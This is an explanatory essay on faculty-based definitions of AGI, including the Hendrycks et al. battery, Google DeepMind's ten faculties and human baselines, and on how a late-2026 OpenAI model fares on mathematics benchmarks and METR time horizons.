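The table shows example tests for each ability and the points that Hendrycks and colleagues gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

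| Ability (10 points each) | Examples of the tests | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Exams in science, social science and history | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Counting letters, writing an essay, proofreading several pages | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Logic problems, finding the rule behind a pattern, planning a trip | 0 | 7 |
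| Working memory | Reordering a list, comparing two tunes, answering questions about a film | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling a story, a face or an instruction days later | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing uses for a pencil in a minute, not making up facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognizing and generating images, rotating shapes mentally | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech, speaking naturally, keeping a beat | 0 | 6 |
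| Speed | Reading, calculating and reacting quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

At least 12 of the 30 points GPT-5 gained came from handling images and sound, including two for working memory. Most of the rest came from reasoning, mathematics, and reading and writing. GPT-5 gained nothing in long-term memory storage, where it failed every test. It also gained nothing in retrieval, where both models earned none of the four points for avoiding made-up facts.

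Most points depend on passing a threshold, so a model can improve a lot and still score 0. To earn the four points for avoiding made-up facts, a model has to give false answers to fewer than 5% of the questions on a test called SimpleQA. A model that cut its rate from 60% to 6% would gain nothing, and a further cut to 4% would earn all four points. Likewise, GPT-4's 0 for reasoning means that it passed none of the reasoning tests, not that it can't reason at all.

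Some thresholds are also harder to meet than others. To earn a point for listing ideas quickly, a model only has to match a typical well-educated adult. For science, it needs the top mark in two of three Advanced Placement exams, which American students take in high school for college credit. That mark often puts a student in the top fifth of those who take the exam. For full marks on Raven's matrices, a set of puzzles about visual patterns, a model has to reach the 90th percentile of a human population, so most adults would not score 100%. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a full score represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the list. They give total scores for the two models but none for a person, so we don't know how far below 100% a typical graduate would score.

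The battery consists of task descriptions, with existing tests added where they help, and anyone can use it to grade a model. Using task descriptions makes it harder for companies to train a model on the exact questions, but it also means two examiners can honestly give the same model different scores.

Hendrycks and colleagues give no score for any 2026 model in the current version of the paper or on their project page, which as of August 2026 still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. In 2025 they thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year, but there seems to be no published score to check that forecast against. The much higher ARC-AGI results of 2026 would not raise the total much by themselves, because the two parts of the battery that Hendrycks and colleagues relate to those tests, finding rules and adapting to changed ones, are worth five points together, and GPT-5 already had two of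 those points.

### What counts as remembering

To test long-term memory storage, an examiner gives the model some information, waits, and asks about it in a new session. In many of the examples, the wait is "48 hours' worth of experiences". The model might have to name a fictional person's hobby, recite a limerick or encrypt a message with a cipher it learned earlier. In other examples, it has to keep following a user's preferences, such as always using the Oxford comma, a week later without a reminder. In another, it has to format a balance sheet according to a standard discussed earlier that week.

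Giving the office system a file of notes would fix the invoices but probably wouldn't raise its score, because examiners have to turn off external tools for these tests. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", in which a model uses a strength to cover for a weakness. Their main example is putting a whole project's documents into the model's context window, the text it can take into account at once. They argue that this takes a lot of computation and fails when a task depends on weeks of accumulated experience. They suggest that real long-term memory might be a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.

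It is less clear how an examiner should treat a memory feature that a company builds into its product. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) criticizes the scheme for letting the examiner choose the conditions for testing memory, the weights of the abilities, and the rule for combining them. It also sees an advantage in the CHC model, because the people proposing the definition can't rewrite the list of abilities to get the verdict they want.

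### Averages that hide a zero

A system with 100% on nine abilities and 0% on the tenth has an arithmetic mean of 90%. Its geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, is 0, and so is its minimum. Hendrycks and colleagues use the arithmetic mean but warn that it can mislead, because a system that scores 90% with no long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total.

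The choice of mean does not affect which systems count as AGI. No ability can score above 100%, so the arithmetic mean, the geometric mean and the minimum each reach 100% only when all ten abilities do. The definition is therefore as strict as a faculty-based definition can be. The choice of mean only affects how close to AGI a system seems before it qualifies, and what its developers should work on next.

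Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a score that penalizes uneven profiles. He uses the generalized mean, which for n abilities with scores s is

M(p) = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) ÷ n]^(1/p)

When p is 1, M(p) is the arithmetic mean. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more. M(p) approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, is the harmonic mean at −1, and approaches the lowest score as p goes to minus infinity. Fourati averaged M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1 to avoid picking a single value.

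| Model | Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | p = 0.5 | Geometric mean (p = 0) | Harmonic mean (p = −1) | Average over p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 24% |

Fourati starts with a GPT-5 score of 58%, one point above the score in the current version of *A Definition of AGI*. His geometric mean of 16% is a bigger problem. GPT-5 scores zero on memory storage, so its geometric mean should be 0. Fourati replaced each zero with a positive number, about a millionth of a full score, so that the formula would still work. A number a thousand times smaller would have given about 8%. The combined score of 24% changes less, and would be about 22% with a true zero.

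The choice of mean affects which abilities a developer would improve first. Fourati considers a future model identical to GPT-5 except that it scores 30% on memory storage instead of 0%. Its arithmetic mean would rise only from 58% to 61%, but its geometric mean would rise from 16% to about 55%. A developer could raise the arithmetic mean by the same three points by improving any weak ability by 30 points, but would start with memory to raise the geometric mean.

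Fourati supports his measure by comparing its scores with results on other tests. It gives GPT-5 24%, which is closer than 58% to the model's 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, and it gives GPT-4 7%, which is close to the model's 6% on another difficult reasoning test. This is weak support, because percentages on different tests have no fixed relation to each other, and newer models have since scored above 90% on ARC-AGI-2.

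A geometric mean can be too strict. A deaf mathematician would score 0 for auditory processing, so her geometric mean would be 0 however well she did on everything else, yet nobody would conclude that she lacks general intelligence. Losing all long-term memory would harm her work far more than deafness does, but the arithmetic and geometric means both treat the two losses alike. A better formula would need to reflect how much each ability matters to the others and to real tasks, which experiments would have to determine.

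### Nothing above 100%

The scheme measures progress only up to human level. GPT-5 already has all ten points for mathematics, so a model that proves theorems no mathematician could prove would also get ten. A machine with 100% overall might be equal to a proficient adult in every ability or vastly better in all of them.

Hendrycks and colleagues did this deliberately to define human-level AI. They observe that current models are narrower overall than well-educated people but "far smarter" at some specific tasks, an advantage the score leaves out. They take their definition of superintelligence from Bostrom's 2014 book and give no test for it.

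Removing the caps alone would not make the score a measure of superhuman ability. A machine that read at ten times human speed might then score 1,000% for speed. Even with 0% on the other nine abilities, it would average 100% and count as an AGI. An uncapped scale would need a stricter rule, such as dominance. It would also need units, which are easy to find for speed but not for the quality of reasoning. Google DeepMind's proposal to compare a machine with the percentiles of a sample of people avoids the need for units, but it can't measure how far a machine exceeds the best person in the sample.

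The paper also gives a goal-based definition, of a "Replacement AI" that performs almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people, so that human labor loses its economic value. Hendrycks and colleagues keep this separate from AGI and say that either could arrive first. If the office system's makers extended it to nearly every job, with robots for the physical ones, it could become a Replacement AI while still relying on its file of notes and scoring 0 for memory storage.

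### Do the same factors exist in machines?

The CHC model describes how people differ, and machines may differ in other ways. Someone who is good at Raven's matrices is usually good at many other mental tasks, which is why psychologists value the puzzles. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that this may not be true of an AI. They gave all ten abilities equal weight because they did not know which ones matter most in machines.

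*The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) goes much further, claiming that a general factor in language models would have nothing in common with human g. It attributes any such factor to the training data, the design of the models, the wording of prompts and the way models split text into pieces. These are plausible influences, but listing them does not prove the claim. The paper also reports that eight models got perfect scores on a 50-question knowledge test, and calculates the odds of this happening by chance as about 1 in 10^120. That figure assumes the models answered by tossing coins, and a simpler explanation is that the test was too easy for them.

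Other researchers have looked for factors directly by treating AI models as the test-takers. An early attempt, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), used 29 models. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), the main factor was comprehension, which correlated with two others, reasoning and language modeling.

Later studies found a single strong factor. Ilić and Gignac removed near-duplicates from a set of 3,862 models in a public repository, leaving 591. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyzed 156 models, and Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) had complete results for 19.

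| Study | Models | Tests | Differences in scores explained by the general factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

All three figures are higher than the 40 to 50% typical of people, but several factors may inflate them. Newer models tend to be better at everything, which makes their scores on different tests rise together. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, his figure fell from 90% to 77%. Models also learn from much the same text, and companies try to improve their results on the same well-known tests. The study of 156 models interprets its result partly as a sign that many popular tests measure the same thing.

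The general factor may be weakening as models specialize. Krakauer found that it explained 92% of the differences on four tests among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024. He found that it explained only 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards, when companies began selling models that reason at length. He cautions that four models are too few to confirm the change.

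Models can also show a strong general factor when their ability is very low. Suppose three models score 10, 20 and 30 on a reasoning test and 5, 10 and 15 on a memory test. The scores correlate perfectly, so one factor explains every difference, yet even the best model is poor at both. Ilić and Gignac similarly note that psychologists find general intelligence in people at every level of ability. They also leave open whether their factor reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning knowledge and skills the models picked up in training.

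### The case for a human list

Hendrycks and colleagues defend their approach by arguing that people are the only existing example of general intelligence and that the CHC model is the best-tested account of human abilities. The research on AI models suggests another argument for it. Neither Ilić and Gignac nor Krakauer included a test of long-term memory storage. If they had, and every model had scored 0 as GPT-4 and GPT-5 did, the test would have produced no factor, because the models' scores would not have differed. Researchers who derived their list of abilities from AI scores alone could therefore miss an ability that every model lacks. The human list includes long-term memory storage because people differ in how well they remember.

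The human list works as a checklist even if machines don't have the same factors as people. A model that remembers a story after 48 hours has done so, whatever its internal structure. The objection has more force when someone uses the score to predict what a model can do outside the tests. An employer can expect a person who does well on all ten abilities to cope with most office jobs, because in people these abilities go together with many others that nobody tested. The employer would have to test a machine for those other abilities. The list is also a poor guide to abilities that people don't have, since human test data could never have revealed them, and a superhuman machine might owe much of its advantage to such abilities.

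## Google DeepMind's ten cognitive faculties and the human baseline

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a machine with a proficient adult, but they publish no total score for any real person. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed giving a large sample of adults the same tasks as the machine and reporting the percentage of adults the machine outperforms in each of ten faculties. Their proposal builds on an earlier Google DeepMind proposal that graded machines by tasks instead of faculties.

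### Levels of AGI

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, reviewed nine definitions of AGI and found that most concern what a system can do rather than how it does it. They followed that principle in their Levels of AGI grid. Its rows grade performance, or how well a system does a task compared with people. Its two columns separate narrow systems, which handle a clearly defined set of tasks, from general ones, which handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

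| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| Virtuoso | 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
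| Superhuman | Better than 100% of people | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

"Skilled adults" are people who have the skill in question, so an examiner would compare a program's English writing only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. A Competent AGI has to reach the median for skilled adults on most cognitive tasks. Probably no individual could do that, since a good accountant is rarely also a good translator, programmer and paralegal. A machine can therefore have a wider range of skills than any person while still being several levels below "Superhuman".

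Each level sets a minimum, so a system can perform much better than its level on some tasks. Genewein and colleagues likewise expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks.

A general system at the Superhuman level is an ASI. Morris and colleagues classify AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as a narrow Superhuman system because it does this one task better than the world's top scientists. They also count tasks that people can't do at all, such as communicating with animals, because a machine that did them would outperform everyone.

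Morris and colleagues deliberately proposed no test. They left open which tasks a general system must do and how many it must pass, though they expected the share to be very high but below 100%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* objects that performance on a set of tasks is only as general as the set, and that the party claiming success usually chooses the set. *Defining AI Agents* describes Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's objection that the grid treats every system as either narrow or general. The office system, which handles most clerical work and little else, fits neither column well. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose several levels of generality instead.

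### The ten faculties

Three years later, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, proposed a list of faculties to test. Morris and Legg worked on both papers. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model comes from correlations between people's test scores, but Burnell and colleagues also drew on laboratory experiments, brain imaging, studies of patients and computer models of thought. They describe eight basic faculties and two composites of these, problem solving and social cognition.

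Someone might instead define superhuman intelligence with a shorter list, such as pattern recognition, learning, inference and decision-making. The last column of the table shows roughly where those four fit among the ten faculties.

| Faculty | What it covers | Closest item on the shorter list |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in and interpreting images, sounds and text | Pattern recognition |
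| Generation | Producing text, speech and actions | None |
| Attention | Focusing on what matters | None |
| Learning | Gaining knowledge and skills from experience, study or instruction | Learning |
| Memory | Storing and retrieving information over time | None |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions | Inference |
| Metacognition | Knowing, monitoring and controlling one's own thinking | None |
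| Executive functions | Planning, resisting habits and switching between tasks | Decision-making |
| Problem solving | Finding solutions to problems in a particular domain | Pattern recognition and decision-making, in part |
| Social cognition | Interpreting social situations and responding appropriately | None |

Of learning, inference, pattern recognition and decision-making, only learning matches a single faculty of the same name. Inference is close to the reasoning faculty, which includes deduction, generalizing from examples, finding the best explanation and drawing analogies. Pattern recognition is spread across several faculties. Recognizing a chair in a photograph is perception, forming the category "chair" from examples is learning, and finding the rule in an unfamiliar puzzle is problem solving. Decision-making falls mostly under executive functions, but changing a strategy after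 noticing a mistake belongs to metacognition.

The shorter list omits generation, attention, memory, metacognition and social cognition. The office system could therefore surpass people on all four items, and so meet a definition based on them, but be unable to remember Monday's instructions on Tuesday, tell when it was guessing or recognize when a customer was being sarcastic.

Burnell and colleagues do not require a machine to use the same mechanisms as a brain. For example, they leave out the distinction between short-term and long-term memory because it describes how human memory works. They ask only how well a system keeps track of information. Unlike a goal-based definition, though, theirs requires separate results for each faculty.

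Google DeepMind calls its list of ten faculties a starting point. Some human faculties may turn out not to matter in machines, and machines already have abilities that people lack, such as sensing distances with lasers.

### From test scores to a profile

An examiner following the protocol first gives the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. Each task should target a specific ability, so she can trace a failure to its cause. The tasks should be private, because a system that has seen them before may only be repeating the answers. They should range from easy to very hard for people and vary in format, since a quirk of one format can raise or lower a score. An independent party should check both the tasks and the results, especially when the company proposing the test also builds the systems.

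A large sample of people then does the same tasks under the same conditions, including the instructions, any worked examples, the answer format and the tools allowed. The sample should be demographically representative of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education. Burnell and colleagues want a wide range of people, but they set this minimum because they also want to predict how systems will handle real situations, which often require knowledge people learn in school.

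Levels of AGI uses a different reference group. On a test of contract law, Morris and colleagues would compare a machine with people who know contract law, while Burnell and colleagues would compare it with a cross-section of adults, most of whom have never studied the subject. A machine could score higher than nearly all of those adults and still be mediocre by lawyers' standards.

The examiner next calculates the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms on each faculty. A system that beats 640 of 1,000 people at attention is at the 64th percentile. To get one score per faculty, she can average the task scores or use a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability. She should also report how uncertain the scores are, because tasks may be badly designed or measure the wrong faculty, and a language model can give very different answers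 when it does the same task twice.

Percentiles make different faculties comparable, but they can exaggerate small differences. Suppose nearly every adult can name 97 to 99 of 100 everyday objects in photographs. A machine that names 96 would rank near the bottom of the sample, although it makes only one more mistake than many of the people.

### Three example profiles

Burnell and colleagues describe three hypothetical profiles and do not say that any of them makes a system an AGI.

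- A system below the human median on at least one faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle in some real situations.
- A system above the median on all ten will probably do well in many real situations.
- A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample across the whole list.

As under a dominance rule, strength in one faculty can't offset weakness in another, so the office system's weak memory would give it the weakest kind of profile.

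Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the median on all ten faculties matches at least half of the sample. That is true for each faculty separately, but the people in the weaker half differ from one faculty to the next. Suppose scores follow a normal curve and every pair of faculties correlates at 0.5, near the average for human mental tests. Then only about 1 person in 11 is below the median on all ten. A system just above the median on every faculty would outscore those people on all ten, but most of the others would beat it on at least one. On the same assumptions, a system at the 99th percentile on every faculty would outscore about 93% of the sample on all ten.

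### Speed, creativity and propensities

Hendrycks and colleagues count speed as one of their ten abilities, but Burnell and colleagues leave it off their list. They consider it only partly cognitive, because a system's speed depends on its hardware and network connection as well as how it thinks. They still want examiners to measure speed across all ten faculties, because a system that fixes a programming error in one minute is more useful than one that takes six hours, and a self-driving car has to notice a hazard in time to avoid it.

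Burnell and colleagues leave out creativity because it is hard to measure objectively. People often call something creative if it is new and good, but they disagree about what is good, especially when it is unlike anything they have seen. Burnell and colleagues also suggest that producing new and good things may be part of general intelligence. Their list covers some of the abilities that contribute to creativity, such as world knowledge and generating a wide variety of ideas. Bostrom's 1998 definition, by contrast, explicitly includes scientific creativity, so a machine at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties might still not meet that definition.

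Propensities are what a system tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. They include how willing it is to take risks and how well its behavior fits human values. The ability to mislead people, for example, is listed under social cognition, but an examiner cannot infer from a high score how often the system will lie. Burnell and colleagues consider propensities critical to safety but would test them separately.

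They also recommend testing a system in the job it will do. Morris and colleagues, for example, had rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert, but thought it might be only Competent in practice because most users did not know how to write good prompts.

### Better than everyone

Good's ultraintelligent machine must far surpass the cleverest person, and the top row of the Levels of AGI grid requires a machine to outperform everybody. Comparing a machine with a sample of people cannot establish that it meets either standard.

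Suppose examiners test 1,000 adults and the scores follow a normal curve. The top 1 in 1,000 lies about 3.1 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread) above the mean. The top 1 in 8 billion, roughly the best person alive, lies about 6.3 above it. On an IQ scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, those scores would be about 146 and 195.

A machine that scored 4 standard deviations above the mean would beat everyone in about 97% of such samples, yet about 250,000 of the world's 8 billion people would score higher. Testing a million people would help less than one might expect, because the top 1 in a million lies only about 4.8 standard deviations above the mean, and 8,000 people would score above that level.

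The problem remains even if real scores do not follow a normal curve so far from the average. If a machine beats all 1,000 people in a random sample, a statistician can be 95% confident only that at most about 0.3% of the population could beat it. In a population of 8 billion, that could be 24 million people.

Burnell and colleagues say that even a very representative sample is unlikely to include the full range of human ability, so a system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties would need further scrutiny. Their illustration of that profile instead shows a system above the highest human score on every faculty. They call exceeding the highest score a somewhat stronger test, but note that the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify.

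The maximum depends heavily on who is in the sample. In nine out of ten random samples of 1,000 people from a normal distribution, the 99th percentile would fall between about 2.1 and 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, while the maximum would fall between about 2.7 and 3.9. The maximum also tends to rise as examiners test more people, so a company could make its system look superhuman by testing fewer. ARC Prize's original baseline, the second-best of ten players, had a similar weakness.

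For some tasks, examiners can look for the best people instead of relying on a random sample to include them. Chess tournaments have already identified the strongest players, and examiners can compare AlphaFold's results with the work of leading specialists. But there is no world championship in attention or metacognition, so examiners would not know whom to test. They could still make a more modest claim that specifies whom the machine surpassed, for example that it beat 1,000 ordinary adults and 50 people with exceptional results on related tests.

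### Can a task isolate one faculty?

Burnell and colleagues acknowledge large gaps in the existing tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many good tests of other faculties do not meet the protocol's requirements because they are public. The day after the paper's date, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced in *Measuring progress toward AGI* a $200,000 competition to design better tests of those four faculties and of executive functions.

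The blog post *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* describes the entry that won the blogger and a partner the prize for executive functions. Their games were simple and had a clear winning strategy, so that a wrong move would point to a particular weakness. In one set of games, the player either gathers resources by hand or spends several turns building a farm that produces them automatically. The goal changes partway through, and the player may have to abandon a half-built farm. One Claude Haiku model identified its farm as a critical mistake, then wrote "I must finish what I started" and kept building. This looks like a failure of executive functions rather than of understanding.

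Another case is less clear. In a battle game, the player has to discover which creatures do best against which opponents. A Qwen model found an ideal match on its third turn but spent about the next ten rechecking worse ones. By the time it committed to the good match, the rules had reversed, and it did not look for a new one. The blogger zxsimon attributes this to poor working memory and a lack of flexibility. Burnell and colleagues put both under executive functions but note that working memory also draws on memory, attention and sometimes reasoning.

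An examiner could separate these causes by changing one feature of the task. If she showed the Qwen model a list of its earlier results and it stopped repeating them, it had probably been losing track of information. Otherwise, she would look for another cause. ARC Prize's two harnesses made a similar comparison possible for GPT-6 Astra.

Metacognition needs a different kind of test, because a model that states its confidence accurately may not act on it. zxsimon considered using bets instead. For example, a right answer could win $1, a wrong one lose $3, and declining to answer cost nothing. Answering is profitable on average only if the chance of being right is above 75%, so a model that answers is acting as if it were at least that confident. Varying the stakes would measure its confidence more precisely. The method assumes that the model maximizes its average winnings. If it avoids risk,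 the examiner will underestimate its confidence.

### Which tools belong to the system?

Burnell and colleagues recommend testing a system as a whole, including any tools or modules its makers have built in. Companies often don't disclose how their systems work, the parts may be hard to separate, and testing the model alone would not show how the product performs. The human brain also consists of different systems that work together.

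Under this approach, the office system's file of notes would count toward its memory if the makers built the file into the product. Hendrycks and colleagues would turn off such external tools. The same machine could therefore have a serious memory weakness under one faculty-based definition and none under the other.

Testing a system together with its tools can credit the system with abilities that come from the tools. Burnell and colleagues compare this to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures how well it searches rather than what it remembers. Burnell and colleagues suggest deciding case by case whether to allow tools, and at the very least giving the people in the baseline the same ones.

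That rule makes the comparison fairer, but it can also remove the difference the examiner wanted to measure. If a clerk and an office system both keep notes, they might both get every invoice right, and the examiner would learn little about their memory. Morris and colleagues argued that the choice should depend on what people normally use. For example, to judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough, one might compare it with a driver who has modern safety aids, since that is the realistic alternative.

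A profile of the whole system also can't show which part is responsible for a result. *Gubernaut* (2026), which describes an add-on control program for language-model agents, addresses this by comparing the same agent with and without the program. An examiner could similarly test the office system with and without its notes and report both scores.

### Tests published since

Two studies from September 2026 compare models with people on some of the ten faculties, but neither produces the full profile that Burnell and colleagues proposed.

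*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from 2025 and earlier on metacognition, self-awareness, social awareness and awareness of their situation. For comparison, 12 high-school students, 12 PhD students and 12 engineers answered 153 of the questions. The best model scored 66.8 out of 100 and the median model 57.9. The engineers averaged 66.7, the PhD students 65.8 and the high-school students 62.7. Most models were considerably weaker than people in metacognition and self-awareness.

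This is weak evidence of superhuman ability. Li and colleagues compared the best of 18 models with the average of each human group, so some of the engineers presumably beat every model. The three groups of 12 are also far from a representative sample. In a pilot, people got full marks on two kinds of question, so no machine could outscore them on those.

*CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes it easier to test people and machines under the same conditions. It converts 258 psychology experiments from 100 papers into a standard format, from which a program generates a web page for people and a matching prompt for models. An AI agent drafts each conversion and a researcher checks it, which takes about an hour on average. Such a system could make large human baselines much easier to collect.

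Their results measure how closely a model's answers resemble people's, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The best of 50 models scored 0.59 on text-based experiments, while the answers of two halves of the human participants matched each other at 0.93. A model that avoids a mistake people tend to make will resemble them less, so a low score does not necessarily mean that it did worse than people. Many of the experiments have no right answer, such as those in which participants judge who is most to blame when several people contributed to an accident. Before examiners can place a machine at the 99th percentile of social cognition, they will have to decide what makes one answer to such a question better than another.

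## A frontier model of late 2026 judged by both kinds of definition

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Greg Brockman, the company's president, said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Judging Astra by each kind of definition requires different evidence, and much of it is missing for both.

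OpenAI has since released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Playtech's *OpenAI lansează GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026) reports that Astra beat the September model by 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost. Those figures come from OpenAI. The September model is the better one to judge because outside groups such as ARC Prize and Epoch AI have tested it.

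### Open problems on a fixed budget

The best independent evidence of what Astra can achieve at a given cost comes from mathematics. Paul Erdős, one of the most prolific mathematicians of the twentieth century, posed many hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom keeps a catalog of them online. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, turned 68 of them into a benchmark for Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. Bloom chose from the 652 problems that were still open in August 2026. He wanted difficult and interesting ones whose solutions would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person produced them. (Strictly, there are 65 problems, two of which the benchmark splits into parts.)

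A model must prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It works without human help or internet access, though it can search 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. It gets one attempt per problem, which ends when it succeeds, has spent $300 or has worked for 72 hours.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives results for five models. A pre-release version of Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, or 3%. It disproved one conjecture in 15 hours for $218 and proved another in 16 hours for $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none. Every model had the same budget, so the results can be compared without adjusting for cost. Astra's lead of two problems is small but probably wasn't luck, since Astra solved both again every time Epoch repeated the attempt.

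Comparing Astra with people is harder. Mathematicians had worked on most of these problems for decades without solving them, so on two of them Astra did better than everyone who had tried. But people score zero on this benchmark only because Bloom left out every problem they had solved. The First Proof project, which Adamczewski and Bloom describe, has the opposite bias. Its problems came from mathematicians who had already solved them but had not published the proofs, so people start with a perfect score. In its second round, four AI systems together earned at least one passing grade on 7 of 10 problems. Neither project shows how Astra and a mathematician would compare on new problems with $300 each. At $100 an hour, that would pay for three hours of the mathematician's time.

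The 3% may also understate Astra's mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean. In May, an OpenAI model settled a famous Erdős problem about distances between points with an 18-page proof. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the paper could cite.

By October 29, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, with or without AI. Many of those solutions were among the more than 700 proofs OpenAI released that month. OpenAI's solutions do not count toward Astra's score because they did not come from Epoch's official test.

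### Counting the failures

Epoch also let Astra try the same problems with larger budgets and different software. Across all attempts, it solved five.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

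The cheapest successful attempts at these five problems cost $1,586 in total, or about $317 a problem. All the attempts cost over $220,000, or more than $44,000 for each problem solved. Most of the difference is the cost of failed attempts, including 172 at other problems. The higher figure is the better one for budgeting work on Erdős problems, since nobody knows in advance which ones Astra can solve.

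OpenAI's figures look more like the lower one. thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the company as saying that an internal version of Astra found solutions to ten problems using roughly $2,000 of computation at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, or about $200 a problem. Bloom called the results "big news", though SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that none had been peer reviewed. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that, with evidence of this kind, "successes are announced and failures are not". Without the number of failures, nobody can work out the success rate or the full cost of a solution.

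When the cost per solution includes failed attempts, avoiding them also counts as progress. If Astra could identify hopeless problems before starting, that cost would fall from $44,000 toward $317, even if it still solved only five problems.

For ordinary work, the evidence comes mostly from the developer. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of everyday computer tasks, at roughly 40 minutes a task, compared with 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored higher in less time, so it is ahead however one weighs score against time. But OpenAI estimated the times by simulation and gives no human score, so this shows only that Astra improved on an earlier model. Most of the other scores in the announcement are each model's best at any level of effort, given without the cost.

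### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time.

To calculate it, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the tasks as quickly as they can. They have about five years of relevant experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than an ordinary average does. Some tasks have only an expert's estimate. METR then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

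chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon, and β determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR (2026) uses the same curve to calculate horizons for other success rates. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. Those figures imply a β of about 0.6, so the model would have roughly a 30% chance of completing a task that takes a person 48 hours.

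Even 70 minutes may be too long. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis, argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long because they describe a task of typical difficulty for its length, while tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty. In METR's own results, on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a model always fails a third of the tasks of some length, its success rate across all tasks of that length can't exceed 67%, however reliable it is on a typical one.

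The horizon does not measure how long a model can work unattended, since models usually finish a task several times faster than people do. It also leaves out cost. METR limits each run but checks that the model had enough computation, so a success at $5 counts the same as one at $500.

METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, unlike much of what people do at work. The professionals also start without background knowledge of the project, so the office system might match a newly hired clerk by this measure and still be far slower than one who has known the firm's customers for years. Horizons also vary between kinds of work. METR (2026) found them 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer tasks than for software, partly because of poor perception, though that result predates Astra.

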